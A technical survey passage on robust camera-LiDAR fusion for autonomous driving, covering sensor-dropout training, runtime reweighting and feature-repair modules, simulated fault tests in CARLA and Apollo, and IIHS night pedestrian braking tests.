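The method also worked on Freiburg Thermal, a road dataset with daytime training images and night-time test images. The second pass raised CMNeXt's score from 20.7 to 34.0, and adding the extra decoders raised it to 35.4. On DELIVER, whose training frames already include night scenes, the second pass lowered the overall score from 47.1 to 42.8. Repeatedly hiding the colour image seems most useful when the training data lack the conditions in which the colour image fails.

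### Failures outside the training

Most of these methods train models with sensors either complete or absent, but a real fault may leave a sensor partly working. CMT and MoME, for example, did worse with a single LiDAR beam than with no LiDAR. Grace-BEV handles partial faults better, scoring 8 points higher with a 120-degree LiDAR view than without any LiDAR, although its training included no narrowed views. Its modules for weighing the two sensors may explain much of this, because plain dropout lowered BEVFusion's score on the same fault from 20.2 to 11.8.

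Improvements are smaller when a sensor delivers corrupted data than when it is missing. Across three detectors and 25 simulated weather settings, Grace-BEV scores 1 to 7 points higher than the original models, compared with about 33 points higher when the LiDAR is missing. At the darkest level of simulated night, the version based on BEVFusion scores 63.6, the same as with blank camera images. It can work without the cameras, but it gains nothing from the dark images, which raised the original BEVFusion's score by about 6 points.

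A model that does well when a sensor is missing also doesn't necessarily do well when a sensor's data is poor. FuseAdapt beats Any2Seg by 11 points on average when sensors are missing from DELIVER, but it scores 61.4 to Any2Seg's 65.7 on frames with an under-exposed camera.

Training on more kinds of fault would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four sensors, each either working or missing, give 15 usable combinations. If each sensor can also send corrupted data, there are 80, before counting different kinds or severities of corruption.

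## Weighing or repairing sensor data while the system runs

Training can't cover every combination of faults, so some methods respond to the data as they arrive. They give less weight to the sensor whose data look worse, or try to correct damaged data before the detector uses them. Damaged data are easier to deal with than missing data. A noisy image of a pedestrian still contains some information that a network may be able to recover. If no image arrives, the network has to infer the pedestrian from another sensor or from earlier frames.

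### A choice of decoder for each object

MoME, the detector by Park and colleagues, starts from a fixed set of object queries. Each query is a list of numbers representing a possible object at a 3D position. A decoder turns the query into a box by gathering relevant features from the sensor data. MoME has three decoders, called experts. One uses camera features, one uses LiDAR features, and one uses both. A small network called the router picks one expert for each query.

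The router takes the features in a small window around the query's position, in both the camera image and the LiDAR's top-down grid, and uses them to compute a probability for each of the three experts. The query goes to the expert with the highest probability. If the LiDAR covers only the road ahead, the joint expert can handle a car in front while the camera expert handles a car behind.

Running all three experts and keeping the most confident answer would triple the decoding work, though it would be simpler. Park and colleagues also point out that the experts' confidence scores are not comparable, so a worse box can score higher.

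They trained the experts on complete data, then froze them and trained only the router. A third of the router's training examples had no LiDAR, a third had no camera images, and the rest had both. The correct choice was the camera expert if the LiDAR was missing, the LiDAR expert if the camera images were missing, and the joint expert if both were present, even at night. The router was therefore never trained to avoid a camera when its images were dark.

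MoME copes fairly well when LiDAR data are partly missing. In the common tests by Zhang and colleagues, it beats the similar detector CMT by 7 points of mAP with a 120-degree LiDAR view. Dark images are a much bigger problem, according to *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* by Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026; not the Dong team that created nuScenes-C). In their nuScenes tests, MoME scored 63.8 mAP with all six cameras blank, but only 44.6 with severely darkened images. Their simulation reduces a mid-grey pixel to about 2% of full brightness and adds noise. Sending every query to the LiDAR expert would probably have avoided most of the 19-point difference. The five other detectors in the test, none of which has such a router, scored between 55 and 59 in the dark.

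Thai and colleagues found a similar problem with corrupted LiDAR data. Their run of MoME scored 42.4 without LiDAR, but 10.8 with simulated crosstalk, which is interference from other LiDARs. Published scores for other fused detectors under crosstalk are close to 68, so the 10.8 may partly reflect a quirk of this run. Still, both results suggest that a router trained only on missing sensors may not detect a sensor sending bad data.

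A network can also combine its experts instead of choosing one. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* weights three experts by how reliable they appear. The network first splits each sensor's features into information both sensors can provide, such as an object's position and size, and information only one can provide, such as colour. If fog hides a car from the camera, the shared part of the LiDAR features can fill in for the camera's. The network trains only on clean data, so its weighting of the experts has to generalise to sensor faults.

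### A mixing weight computed from LiDAR features

Grace-BEV, by Zhang and colleagues, makes one choice for the whole frame. A router mixes the features from its two camera paths, A with LiDAR distances and B without:

$$F_{\text{image}}=\alpha F_A+(1-\alpha)F_B$$

The router calculates α, a number between 0 and 1, by passing the average and maximum of each LiDAR feature over the whole grid through a small network. A second module, the gate, then multiplies every number in the mixed camera features and the LiDAR features by a learned factor between 0 and 1. These factors can vary by location, so the gate can reduce the LiDAR features on only one side of the car.

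Zhang and colleagues tested the router by replacing α in the finished detector with values from simpler rules. The point-count rule, for example, raises α when the LiDAR returns more points.

| Rule for α (scores in mAP) | 4 LiDAR beams | No LiDAR | 120-degree LiDAR | Missing object returns | No cameras | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 46.9 | 32.8 | 41.1 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 48.9 |
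| Point density | 45.3 | 29.4 | 37.0 | 54.2 | 59.4 | 45.1 |
| Point count | 44.8 | 29.1 | 36.6 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 44.6 |
| Always path B (α = 0) | 32.6 | 31.6 | 38.0 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 39.1 |
| Equal mix of A and B | 25.6 | 24.1 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 35.5 |
| Chosen at random | 24.3 | 22.8 | 32.8 | 41.9 | 50.7 | 34.5 |
| Always path A (α = 1) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 25.3 | 61.2 | 19.4 |

The learned router beats the point-count rule by about 4 points on average. This comparison favours the router because the rest of the detector was trained with it, while the other rules were substituted only for the test. Training a detector with the point-count rule might remove much of the difference, and engineers could check that rule more easily than the router. When the LiDAR fails completely, always using path B scores only 1.2 points lower than using the router.

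The average value of α falls from 0.81 on clean data to about 0.49 when the LiDAR is missing, whereas a measure of the LiDAR's health would fall close to zero. Zhang and colleagues say α is not a calibrated estimate of reliability, because training adjusts it only to improve detection. Its values on clean and badly damaged data also overlap considerably, so a car could not use it as a fault alarm.

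The average α of 0.49 is hard to reconcile with the table. The router uses only LiDAR features, so an empty point cloud should produce the same features and the same α in every frame. Yet without LiDAR, the router scores 32.8 with an average α of 0.49, while fixing α at 0.5 gives a score of 24.1.

The router receives no camera features, so only the gate can respond to a damaged camera. With all cameras blank, the detector scores 56.0 with the router alone, 57.8 with the gate alone and 63.6 with both. The router matters more than the gate when the LiDAR is missing. The detector then scores 28.5 with the router alone, 15.5 with the gate alone and 32.8 with both.

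Grace-BEV's full design also helps when only parts of the LiDAR data are missing. Its lead over BEVFusion grows from 4 to 9 points as the number of damaged regions around objects rises from one to three.

### Fusion guided by a description of the scene

The features around one object may not show that the whole scene is foggy. *SARFusion* therefore gives a router like MoME's an additional estimate of the overall conditions, calculated from both camera and LiDAR features. During training, a text encoder converts a short description of each scene's conditions into a list of numbers. The network learns to produce a similar list from the sensor data, so it needs no text after training.

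On clean nuScenes data, the scene estimate raises mAP from 70.8 to 71.1. A version with a single joint decoder and no router scores 70.7, so routing and the scene estimate together add only 0.4 points. The router has little to correct in clean data, and the paper does not test how much the scene estimate contributes in bad weather.

In simulated fog, *SARFusion* reports a score of 69.2, compared with 61.4 for CMT, the strongest competitor in its comparison. But the stabilizer study by Dong and colleagues lists CMT at 66.3 in fog and MoME at 67.9, which would leave *SARFusion* only 1.3 points ahead of MoME. *SARFusion* also shows that most queries go to the camera branch when the LiDAR fails and to the LiDAR branch when the cameras fail, but it gives no detection scores for these cases.

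CAFuser (2025) and its successor DGFusion, both by Brödermann and colleagues, apply the same idea to segmentation. Both turn the camera features into a condition token, a short list of numbers that represents the weather and lighting. Text descriptions again guide the training. The token joins the camera features in the fusion step and influences what the network takes from the LiDAR, radar and event camera.

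DGFusion adds a local token for each small window of the image, based on the distance of whatever appears there. Distance matters because fog, for example, limits the LiDAR's range. The network learns these distances from the LiDAR data, which contain false echoes in bad weather, so training ignores the 20% of points that differ most from the network's current predictions.

DGFusion scores 61.0 panoptic quality (PQ) on MUSES, compared with 59.7 for CAFuser. DGFusion's lead is 2.6 points in snow and 0.8 in clear weather. Its score drops to 60.4 without the condition token and to 60.3 without the distance tokens, so each adds less than a point.

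Both models compute the condition token from the camera alone, which is their weakness. This is reasonable on an ordinary night, because a dark image is good evidence that it is dark. But if the camera fails, a blank or muddy image may produce a token for night or fog, or one that never occurred in training. A wrong token alone might do little harm, since removing the token from DGFusion lowers its score by only 0.65 points.

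More importantly, DGFusion relies on the camera to combine data from its sensors. In each window, the camera features determine what the network takes from the other sensors, and the network then adds the camera features to the result. With a blank image, it would have to select LiDAR data using meaningless features. Brödermann and colleagues report no test of DGFusion without the camera, so it is unknown how much performance would drop. Calculating the condition token from all the sensors, much as *SARFusion* does, would fix only part of the problem.

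### Estimating how much damage has changed an image

*UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) estimates the camera's reliability separately at each location. Its model performs panoptic segmentation on LiDAR points instead of pixels. It arranges the points as a panoramic image around the car and moves the camera features to the matching positions.

During training, the program makes a damaged copy of an image, for example by adding noise, changing the brightness or blanking it. A frozen encoder processes the original and the copy, and the distance *d* between their features shows how much the damage matters at each location. A small network learns to estimate *d* from the damaged features alone, because a car on the road has no clean copy for comparison. The estimate becomes an uncertainty *U*, and the model multiplies the camera features by

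$$1-U=e^{-d}$$

The camera features count in full when *d* is 0, for 37% when it is 1, and for 5% when it is 3. The model then adds them to the LiDAR features, so a very uncertain image leaves the LiDAR features almost unchanged. The estimates correlate with the true changes at 0.96 for blank images, 0.73 for fog and 0.64 for changes of colour.

Mohan and colleagues compared UP-Fuse with three other camera-LiDAR models. For the test with a missing camera, they retrained all three with the same camera dropout as UP-Fuse, which makes the comparison fairer than most. Separately, they trained every model on daytime scenes and tested it on real night scenes.

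| Model (scores in PQ) | LiDAR-only version | Both sensors | Both, camera removed | Night, LiDAR-only version | Night, both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 | 63.1 | 60.0 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 60.6 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

When the camera fails, the other three models score 4 to 5 points lower than their own LiDAR-only versions, despite the dropout training. UP-Fuse scores only 1.2 points lower than its LiDAR-only version.

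At night, adding the camera lowers the scores of the other three models by 2 to 3 points and leaves UP-Fuse's almost unchanged. UP-Fuse gains nothing from the night images, though, and the LiDAR-only version of IAL beats it by more than a point. The night test has only 15 scenes and lacks four of the object classes. UP-Fuse was also partly prepared for darkness, because part of its training recolours daytime images to match other datasets, including the night photographs of Dark Zurich.

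The uncertainty estimate also makes training on damaged images worthwhile. Adding these images alone lowered UP-Fuse's score on clean data from 79.6 to 78.9, but adding the estimate as well raised the score to 80.7.

UP-Fuse can reduce the influence of a misaligned camera but can't realign it. When the camera is misaligned by up to 5 degrees, UP-Fuse loses 4.4 points, while the other models lose more than 8. It does not estimate the reliability of the LiDAR, which it also needs to place the camera features, so it offers no protection if the LiDAR fails.

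### Correcting features in a finished detector

The methods so far require a new fusion network. A manufacturer that has already tested a detector thoroughly may prefer to leave it unchanged and add a small correcting module. Thai and colleagues developed Boundary Feature Repair for this purpose. It corrects features just before the detector uses them:

$$C' = C + \gamma \odot R(C)$$

Here *C* is the original camera features, *R* is a small network that calculates a correction, and γ sets the strength of the correction for each kind of feature. For instance, if fog reduces a feature from 5 to 3, *R* can learn to add about 2 when the surrounding features suggest fog. Every γ starts at zero, so the detector initially behaves as it did without the repair module. Training changes only this module, to improve detection rather than to match clean features closely.

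The LiDAR version differs slightly. It processes the data in several ways, compares the results with the original features at each location, and adds a weighted mix of the differences.

The main test uses the detector Focals Conv-F on KITTI-C, the set of artificially damaged KITTI data.

| Condition (AP for cars) | Original | Camera repair | LiDAR repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.9 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.0 |
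| Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 | 38.8 | 54.7 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 61.7 | 46.8 | 62.2 |
| Fog | 45.1 | 61.3 | 47.2 | 60.3 |
| Moving objects | 28.2 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Average of 20 corruptions | 73.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.0 |

With both repairs, the relative corruption error falls from 14.3 to 10.5 and the score on clean data hardly changes. Snow, rain and fog account for more than four fifths of the average gain. Repairing the camera features alone provides most of that gain, although these conditions damage the LiDAR data too.

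Thai and colleagues trained the camera-repair module on 12 kinds of image corruption at the three mildest severity levels. If these include KITTI-C's snow, rain and fog, as seems likely, the test only shows that the module can repair kinds of damage it was trained on. Even after repair, the detector scores well below RoboFusion, a detector trained from the start to be robust with the help of a large pretrained image model. RoboFusion's published average on KITTI-C is 81.7, with 85.3 in snow.

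Results are weaker with MoME on nuScenes. The repair improves the score under 11 of 21 corruptions and raises the average from 62.2 to 63.2, but lowers the score on clean data by half a point. It adds almost 7 points in strong sunlight and 2 points when the LiDAR view shrinks to 120 degrees. Thai and colleagues did not design the method to replace missing data, and when the LiDAR is missing altogether, the score falls slightly, from 42.4 to 42.1.

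The Post Fusion Stabilizer, by Dong and colleagues, corrects the features after the detector has merged them in the top-down grid. The original detector again stays frozen. The correction has three steps:

1. It rescales each kind of feature across the whole grid to counter general shifts, such as those caused by dark images.
2. It estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for every grid cell. In training, the target is the share of the cell's LiDAR points that survived the damage.
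3. It calculates a correction and applies it mainly where the reliability is low.

The stabilizer raises BEVFusion's score in simulated darkness from 58.8 to 63.2 mAP, and with simulated raindrops on the lenses from 60.0 to 63.6. With every camera blank, the scores are 62.6 without the stabilizer and 63.8 with it. The original BEVFusion does almost 4 points worse with dark images than with blank ones, and the stabilizer cuts that gap to 0.6 points. Since dark images still give a lower score than blank ones, there is little sign that the stabilizer recovers useful information from them.

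When most of the LiDAR's beams are missing, the stabilizer raises BEVFusion's score from 12.1 to 17.5. That is still far below the 32.6 a camera-only detector reached in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The stabilizer was also trained on the same eight kinds of fault that these tests use.

Dong and colleagues then tried the stabilizer on 200 frames from their own car, which had one forward camera and a 32-beam LiDAR. Without further training, it raised BEVFusion's score from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night. The larger gain at night fits the simulated results, but the sample is small and comes from one car.

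### Working without the missing data

If a sensor sends nothing, the software can skip it. SB-BEVFusion, by Essl and colleagues, averages the camera and LiDAR features when both sensors work. When one is missing, it passes on the other's features unchanged. The same later layers process the features whether they come from both sensors, the camera alone or the LiDAR alone, and training includes examples of all three cases.

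| Detector (scores in mAP) | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

SB-BEVFusion loses only 3 points without its cameras, but without its LiDAR it does much worse than UniBEV. This may be because Essl and colleagues kept BEVFusion's original sensor encoders frozen, so the camera encoder could not adapt to working alone.

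This design needs a reliable signal that a sensor is missing. If the sensor keeps sending bad data and nothing flags the fault, its features still make up half of the average. On five kinds of damage from MultiCorrupt, SB-BEVFusion keeps 76.8% of its clean detection score, compared with 74.9% for BEVFusion and 76.6% for UniBEV.

None of these methods can help while both sensors are out. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) fills such gaps with a module that attaches to a frozen detector and stores the features from the last six frames. When a sensor drops out, a small network predicts how that sensor's features have changed since the previous frame and adds the change to the stored features. A second network estimates how uncertain the prediction is at each location, so the module can rely less on doubtful features when it uses one sensor's features to improve the other's.

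In the ModalPatch test, each sensor has the same chance of dropping out in any frame, independently of the other. Both sensors are missing in 9% of frames at a dropout rate of 30%, and in 25% of frames at a rate of 50%. Each cell in the table gives the score without ModalPatch, then the score with it.

| Detector (scores in mAP) | No data lost | 10% lost | 30% lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
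| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 → 62.7 | 48.9 → 56.6 | 35.5 → 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 60.7 → 63.4 | 43.3 → 50.6 | 27.7 → 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 → 68.0 | 42.9 → 58.8 | 27.2 → 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 62.9 → 68.7 | 45.4 → 59.0 | 27.9 → 44.1 |

The gains are large, especially for CMT and MEFormer, but the scores without ModalPatch look low. CMT scores about 70 mAP with both sensors, 62 with LiDAR only and 38 with cameras only. Weighting these scores by how often each case occurs at a 30% drop rate, and counting frames without data as zero, gives roughly 55, whereas the reported score without ModalPatch is 42.9. This estimate is rough because mAP is not a simple average over frames, but part of the gain may come from how the original detectors handled missing frames in this test.

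Random dropouts also tend to be short. At a 30% rate, the chance that a given sensor misses three particular frames in a row is under 3%. A cut cable causes a much longer gap. During a gap, ModalPatch stores its own predictions in place of real features, so after six missing frames its memory of that sensor contains only predictions. The other sensor can still detect new objects if it works, but if both are out, no prediction can include a pedestrian who steps into the road during the gap.

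### Clean accuracy and added computation

A module that runs all the time must not reduce accuracy on clean data and must leave enough time for braking. The table compares several methods with the models they extend.

| Method | Added to | Change in clean score | Extra parameters (millions) | Extra time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace-BEV | BEVFusion | +1.4 mAP | 1.2 | 0.05 ms |
| Boundary Feature Repair | Focals Conv-F | +0.1 AP | 0.1 | 3.5 ms |
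| Boundary Feature Repair | MoME | −0.5 mAP | 0.9 | 5.8 ms |
| Post Fusion Stabilizer | BEVFusion | +0.3 mAP | 3.3 | 5.7 ms |
| Post Fusion Stabilizer | UniBEV | 0.0 mAP | 3.3 | 19 ms |
| DGFusion | CAFuser | +1.3 PQ | 1.8 | 4 ms |

Most of these methods reduce clean accuracy little or not at all, and changes of half a point could be due to chance. ModalPatch should not affect the clean score, because the detector uses its own features whenever both sensors work. Grace-BEV adds surprisingly little time, given its second camera path and gate.

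The choice of detector clearly affects speed more than the added module does, though the times are only a rough guide because the teams used different hardware. In the tests by Thai and colleagues, MoME takes about 254 milliseconds per frame, during which a car at 50 mph travels 5.7 metres. The car travels another 13 centimetres in the time the repair module adds. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, BEVFusion takes 71 milliseconds, or 1.6 metres at the same speed, and the stabilizer adds enough time for another 13 centimetres.

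## Fault tests in simulated driving

A perception score measures a model's output, not the driving that results. Missing a van parked on the other side of the road and missing a pedestrian ahead may lower the score equally, but only the second error is likely to cause a crash. So researchers also put sensor faults into complete driving systems in a simulator and record how the car drives.

### How a late detection becomes a collision

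Suppose a car is travelling at 50 mph (22.4 metres a second) when a pedestrian steps onto the road 50 metres ahead. As in the earlier stopping-distance example, the car travels 11.2 metres in the half second the software takes to react, then another 36.6 metres while braking, so it stops about 2 metres short of the pedestrian.

If the detection comes 0.3 seconds late, the car travels further before it brakes:

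$$\text{delay} \times \text{speed} = 0.3 \times 22.4 = 6.7 \text{ metres}$$

The car needs 36.6 metres to stop but has only 32.1, so it hits the pedestrian at about 17 mph. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, it hits them at about 28 mph.

Slow computation is one cause of delay. Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) explain in *ADPerf* that a system receiving ten LiDAR scans a second drops any frame that takes more than 100 milliseconds to process. One dropped frame would use up almost the whole margin in this example. They also write that a delayed detection is as hazardous as a missed one. That overstates the danger of delay in this example, because a car that never detected the pedestrian would hit them at 50 mph.

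Darkness can delay a detection even if the computer is fast. If the model first detects the pedestrian at 43 metres instead of 50, the detection is 0.3 seconds late. At ten frames a second, that is three missed frames, which would hardly change a detection score averaged over a whole drive.

### Detection scores as a guide to driving

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) tested how different perception errors affect collisions. Their simulated car had to cross a junction through a line of five vehicles that had right of way. In about half of 18,356 runs, they altered the vehicle positions that the car's control software received.

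Delays of 0.29 and 0.58 seconds raised the odds of a collision, as did missed vehicles and blind regions. Multiplying every vehicle's distance from the junction by a random factor between 0 and 2 reduced the gaps between vehicles but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision. The random factor would probably lower a detection score more than the delays would, because it can misplace a vehicle by far more than the 4.4 metres possible with the shorter delay.

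In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 detectors in the driving simulator CARLA and found that the nuScenes Detection Score correlated better with driving performance than average precision did. This may be because the score includes errors in speed and heading, and the car needs accurate estimates of both to predict where other road users will go.

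*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) compared results on recorded data with drives in a real car and found only a moderate link between them. For a LiDAR-based system, the share of detections lost had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the failure rate on the road, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Thinning out the LiDAR points removed up to 35% of detections, yet the car completed its route, while random noise removed less than 10% and led to a collision in one run. The paper reports that nearby vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections, and suggests that these gaps were enough to cause some of the collisions.

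### Closed-loop tests and their scores

In an open-loop test, the model plans a path for each recorded frame, but the next frame shows what the original driver did, regardless of the plan. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that its model's collision rate on nuScenes was 0.09% with normal camera images and 1.83% with blank ones, so the model still avoided a collision about 98% of the time when it could not see the road.

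In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the car, so an error changes what the sensors record next. If a damaged image leaves the car pointing 2 degrees off course at 30 mph, it drifts sideways at 47 centimetres a second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would cross the line in under two seconds. Its camera would also record the road from an angle that may be rare in the training data, which can lead to further errors.

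Many closed-loop tests use CARLA, which also produced the DELIVER images. Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers before the run ends. The infraction score starts at 1, and each offence multiplies it by a penalty. The two are then multiplied:

$$\text{driving score} = \text{route completion} \times \text{infraction score}$$

Under CARLA's usual penalties, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the infraction score by 0.5 and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. A car that does both and completes 80% of its route has a driving score of 80 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28. A car that stops safely after 28% of the route because a sensor has failed also scores 28. Giving both cars the same score is a serious weakness in a fault test, where stopping may be the right response.

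*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark, mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97. The benchmark's default controller could also replace a model's own steering.

### Unequal sensor damage in CARLA

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, tested a camera-LiDAR model that estimates how reliable each part of its sensor data is. During training, a program damages the data and records the damage *M* at each location, from 0 (none) to 1 (destroyed). The network learns to raise its uncertainty *V* accordingly:

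$$V_{\text{target}} = V_{\text{clean}}\,e^{\alpha M}$$

For most outputs α is 3, so the target for a destroyed area is about 20 times the clean value. The model then reduces the features from uncertain areas in both sensors, as UP-Fuse does for its camera. It also divides the overall weight between the camera and the LiDAR, and each gets at least 0.15.

The test used Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. For each route, the team picked one of eight camera faults (including night) and one of five LiDAR faults, then applied one or both to every frame. The table gives the mean driving score over three runs.

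| Model (driving score) | Camera damaged | LiDAR damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 | – | – |
| LiDAR only | – | 16.8 | – |
| Equal-weight fusion | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Variance-guided fusion | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Variance-guided fusion beats TransFuser, an established fusion model, by 8.5 to 13.7 points. The size of each lead is uncertain because scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 points for these two models. Variance-guided fusion also trained on the 13 fault types. The baselines used the same driving data, but it is unclear whether they trained on damaged copies of it too. If they did not, some of the lead may come from the training rather than the uncertainty estimates.

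The table can't show whether the model degrades gracefully, because each single-sensor model drove with its only sensor damaged. The useful comparison would be with LiDAR alone when the camera is damaged, and with the camera alone when the LiDAR is damaged. Tao and colleagues also give no driving scores with undamaged sensors.

They tested whether the uncertainty estimates rise when damage is more severe than in training. Severity is the average damage over the whole image or LiDAR grid.

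| Fault | Severity in training | Average severity in test | Uncertainty relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 30–65% | 60% | 7.1 times |
| Mud on the camera lens | 5–30% | 59% | 11.8 times |
| Motion blur | 23–68% | 91% | 29.1 times |
| Blocked LiDAR sector | 8–25% | 64% | 37.7 times |
| Colour shift | 1–7% | 11% | 1.1 times |

The estimates rise strongly for most of these faults, including three well outside the training range. The colour shift is an exception, but the model was trained to produce a rise of only about 1.4 times at that severity. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show the model would detect an unfamiliar kind of fault, because these are stronger versions of familiar ones.

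The model also produces a single uncertainty value for the planned path, which the car could use as a signal to slow down or stop. Tao and colleagues say this value rises under severe or combined damage, but they publish no measurements of it, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

At night, the camera's share of trust fell by only 0.01, so the model must have relied mainly on reducing the features from uncertain areas. In one illustrated night drive, TransFuser mistook a gravel shoulder for road and drove off the road at a bend, while the new model completed the route.

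### Searching for faults that make Apollo fail

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Baidu's Apollo, a complete driving system that companies use on public roads. They modelled 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults and tried each in 100 simulated traffic scenarios.

Every scenario ran with and without the fault, and a violation counted only if the fault-free run had none. A violation could be a collision, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light, or failing to reach the destination. The published counts combine all of these, so they include more than crashes.

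For each fault, a genetic algorithm searched for harmful settings, such as the position and size of a mud spot. It started with random settings, kept those that brought the car closest to a collision or furthest from its normal path, and varied them to produce the next set. Over ten repeats, the search found violations in an average of about 835 of the 2,400 combinations of fault and scenario.

| Fault (violations per 100 scenarios) | Camera | LiDAR |
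|---|---|---|
| Sensor pointing the wrong way | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted from its mounting position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10.2 (rain), 22.6 (snow) | 85.8 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Noise from internal faults | 33.3 | 51.0 |

LiDAR faults caused violations in 77% of scenarios on average, compared with 14% for camera faults. Apollo's design helps explain the difference. According to Pham and colleagues, its fusion step waits for a LiDAR scan before it adds data from the other sensors. BEVFusion also depended far more on LiDAR than on cameras in the removal tests.

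Darkening the camera images caused a violation in only 0.4% of scenarios. This supports the view that a fused system can cope with a dark image while its LiDAR works, though real night images also contain glare and blur. Camera faults matter more when LiDAR cannot supply the same information, such as the color of a traffic light. When a fault tinted the image red, Apollo classified green lights as red and stopped. With a yellow tint, it classified yellow lights as green and drove through.

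The search looks for the worst settings, so the counts do not measure how often these faults would cause trouble on the road. A score of 95 means the search found harmful LiDAR angles in 95 scenarios, not that a typical knock to the sensor would cause a violation 95% of the time. Random settings produced fewer violations.

### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving models write a short explanation of the scene along with a planned path. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a camera-based model of this kind, on 1,996 recorded scenes. Dimming the images to 40% brightness changed the explanation in 39% of scenes, but the average error of the planned path rose only from 2.00 to 2.06 metres. Heavy noise changed 53% of explanations and raised the error to 2.30 metres.

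The path moved about five times as much when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using such changes as a warning. However, a car driving in the dark has no bright copy of the scene for comparison, so a warning system would need another reference.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) corrupted both camera and LiDAR data. Path errors stayed fairly stable for UniAD and VAD, two models without a language component, but both models did poorly on collisions. Both studies used recorded scenes, so they do not show how errors would build up during a drive.

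A small increase in damage can also cause a sudden failure. In one scene from *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a comparison model's planning score fell only from 94 to 86 as the blur radius rose to 5, but at radius 6 its planned path left the road. The scene was chosen to illustrate this kind of failure, so it does not show how common such failures are.

### Simulated faults and real ones

A simulator can run the same scene with and without a fault, which gives much better evidence of what the fault caused than a real crash does. It can also repeat rare faults hundreds of times without endangering anyone, and pause while a program calculates how the fault degrades the sensor data. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that one detailed snow simulation took about 36 seconds per LiDAR scan on their car's computer. The limit for live driving was 0.2 seconds, so they had to use a simpler version on the road.

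The simulated world is simplified. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built on CARLA, lists as weaknesses the simulator's limited visual realism and replayed traffic that does not react to the tested car. The night fault used by Tao and colleagues darkens a finished image and changes its colour and contrast, so it has much the same limits as a darkened photograph. Their faults also last for a whole route, while a real sensor may fail briefly and recover.

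Tian and colleagues tried to reproduce some of their simulated failures on a real car running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, moved the LiDAR, and shone a strong light at the sensors. About 60% of the selected camera failures recurred, compared with about 80% of the LiDAR failures and 92% of the failures with strong light on both sensors. But the team chose only cases that had failed in simulation, so the test could not reveal faults that are dangerous only on the road.

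## Track tests, rules and crash investigations

Tian and colleagues chose the faults they tested on a real car. Safety organisations and regulators study the cars people buy and judge whether the whole vehicle stops in time. Stopping in time depends on the headlights, sensors, software and brakes together, so a failed test rarely shows which of them caused the failure.

### Braking for pedestrians at night

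Most new cars have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. Cars with AEB have 27% fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to The Detroit Bureau. But Autoblog (2022) reports that an IIHS study found no benefit at night, when most pedestrian deaths occur.

IIHS added a night test in 2022. A car drives towards an adult dummy that either crosses the road or walks along it. The car approaches the crossing dummy at 12 and 25 mph, and the one walking along the road at 25 and 37 mph. IIHS left out the child dummy it uses in the daytime test because crashes in the dark rarely involve children.

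IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating of "superior" at night. Almost half of the systems had earned it in the daytime test. Twelve of the 23 earned a basic score or no credit at night. The Nissan Pathfinder was the only vehicle that avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every speed, according to Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Evaluation* (2022).

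Headlight reach probably doesn't explain most of these failures. With the half-second reaction and hard braking assumed in the earlier stopping-distance example, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 37 mph. Even the shortest low beams IIHS has measured reach 38 metres. Many of the cars must therefore have detected a lit dummy too late, or braked too late or too gently after detecting it.

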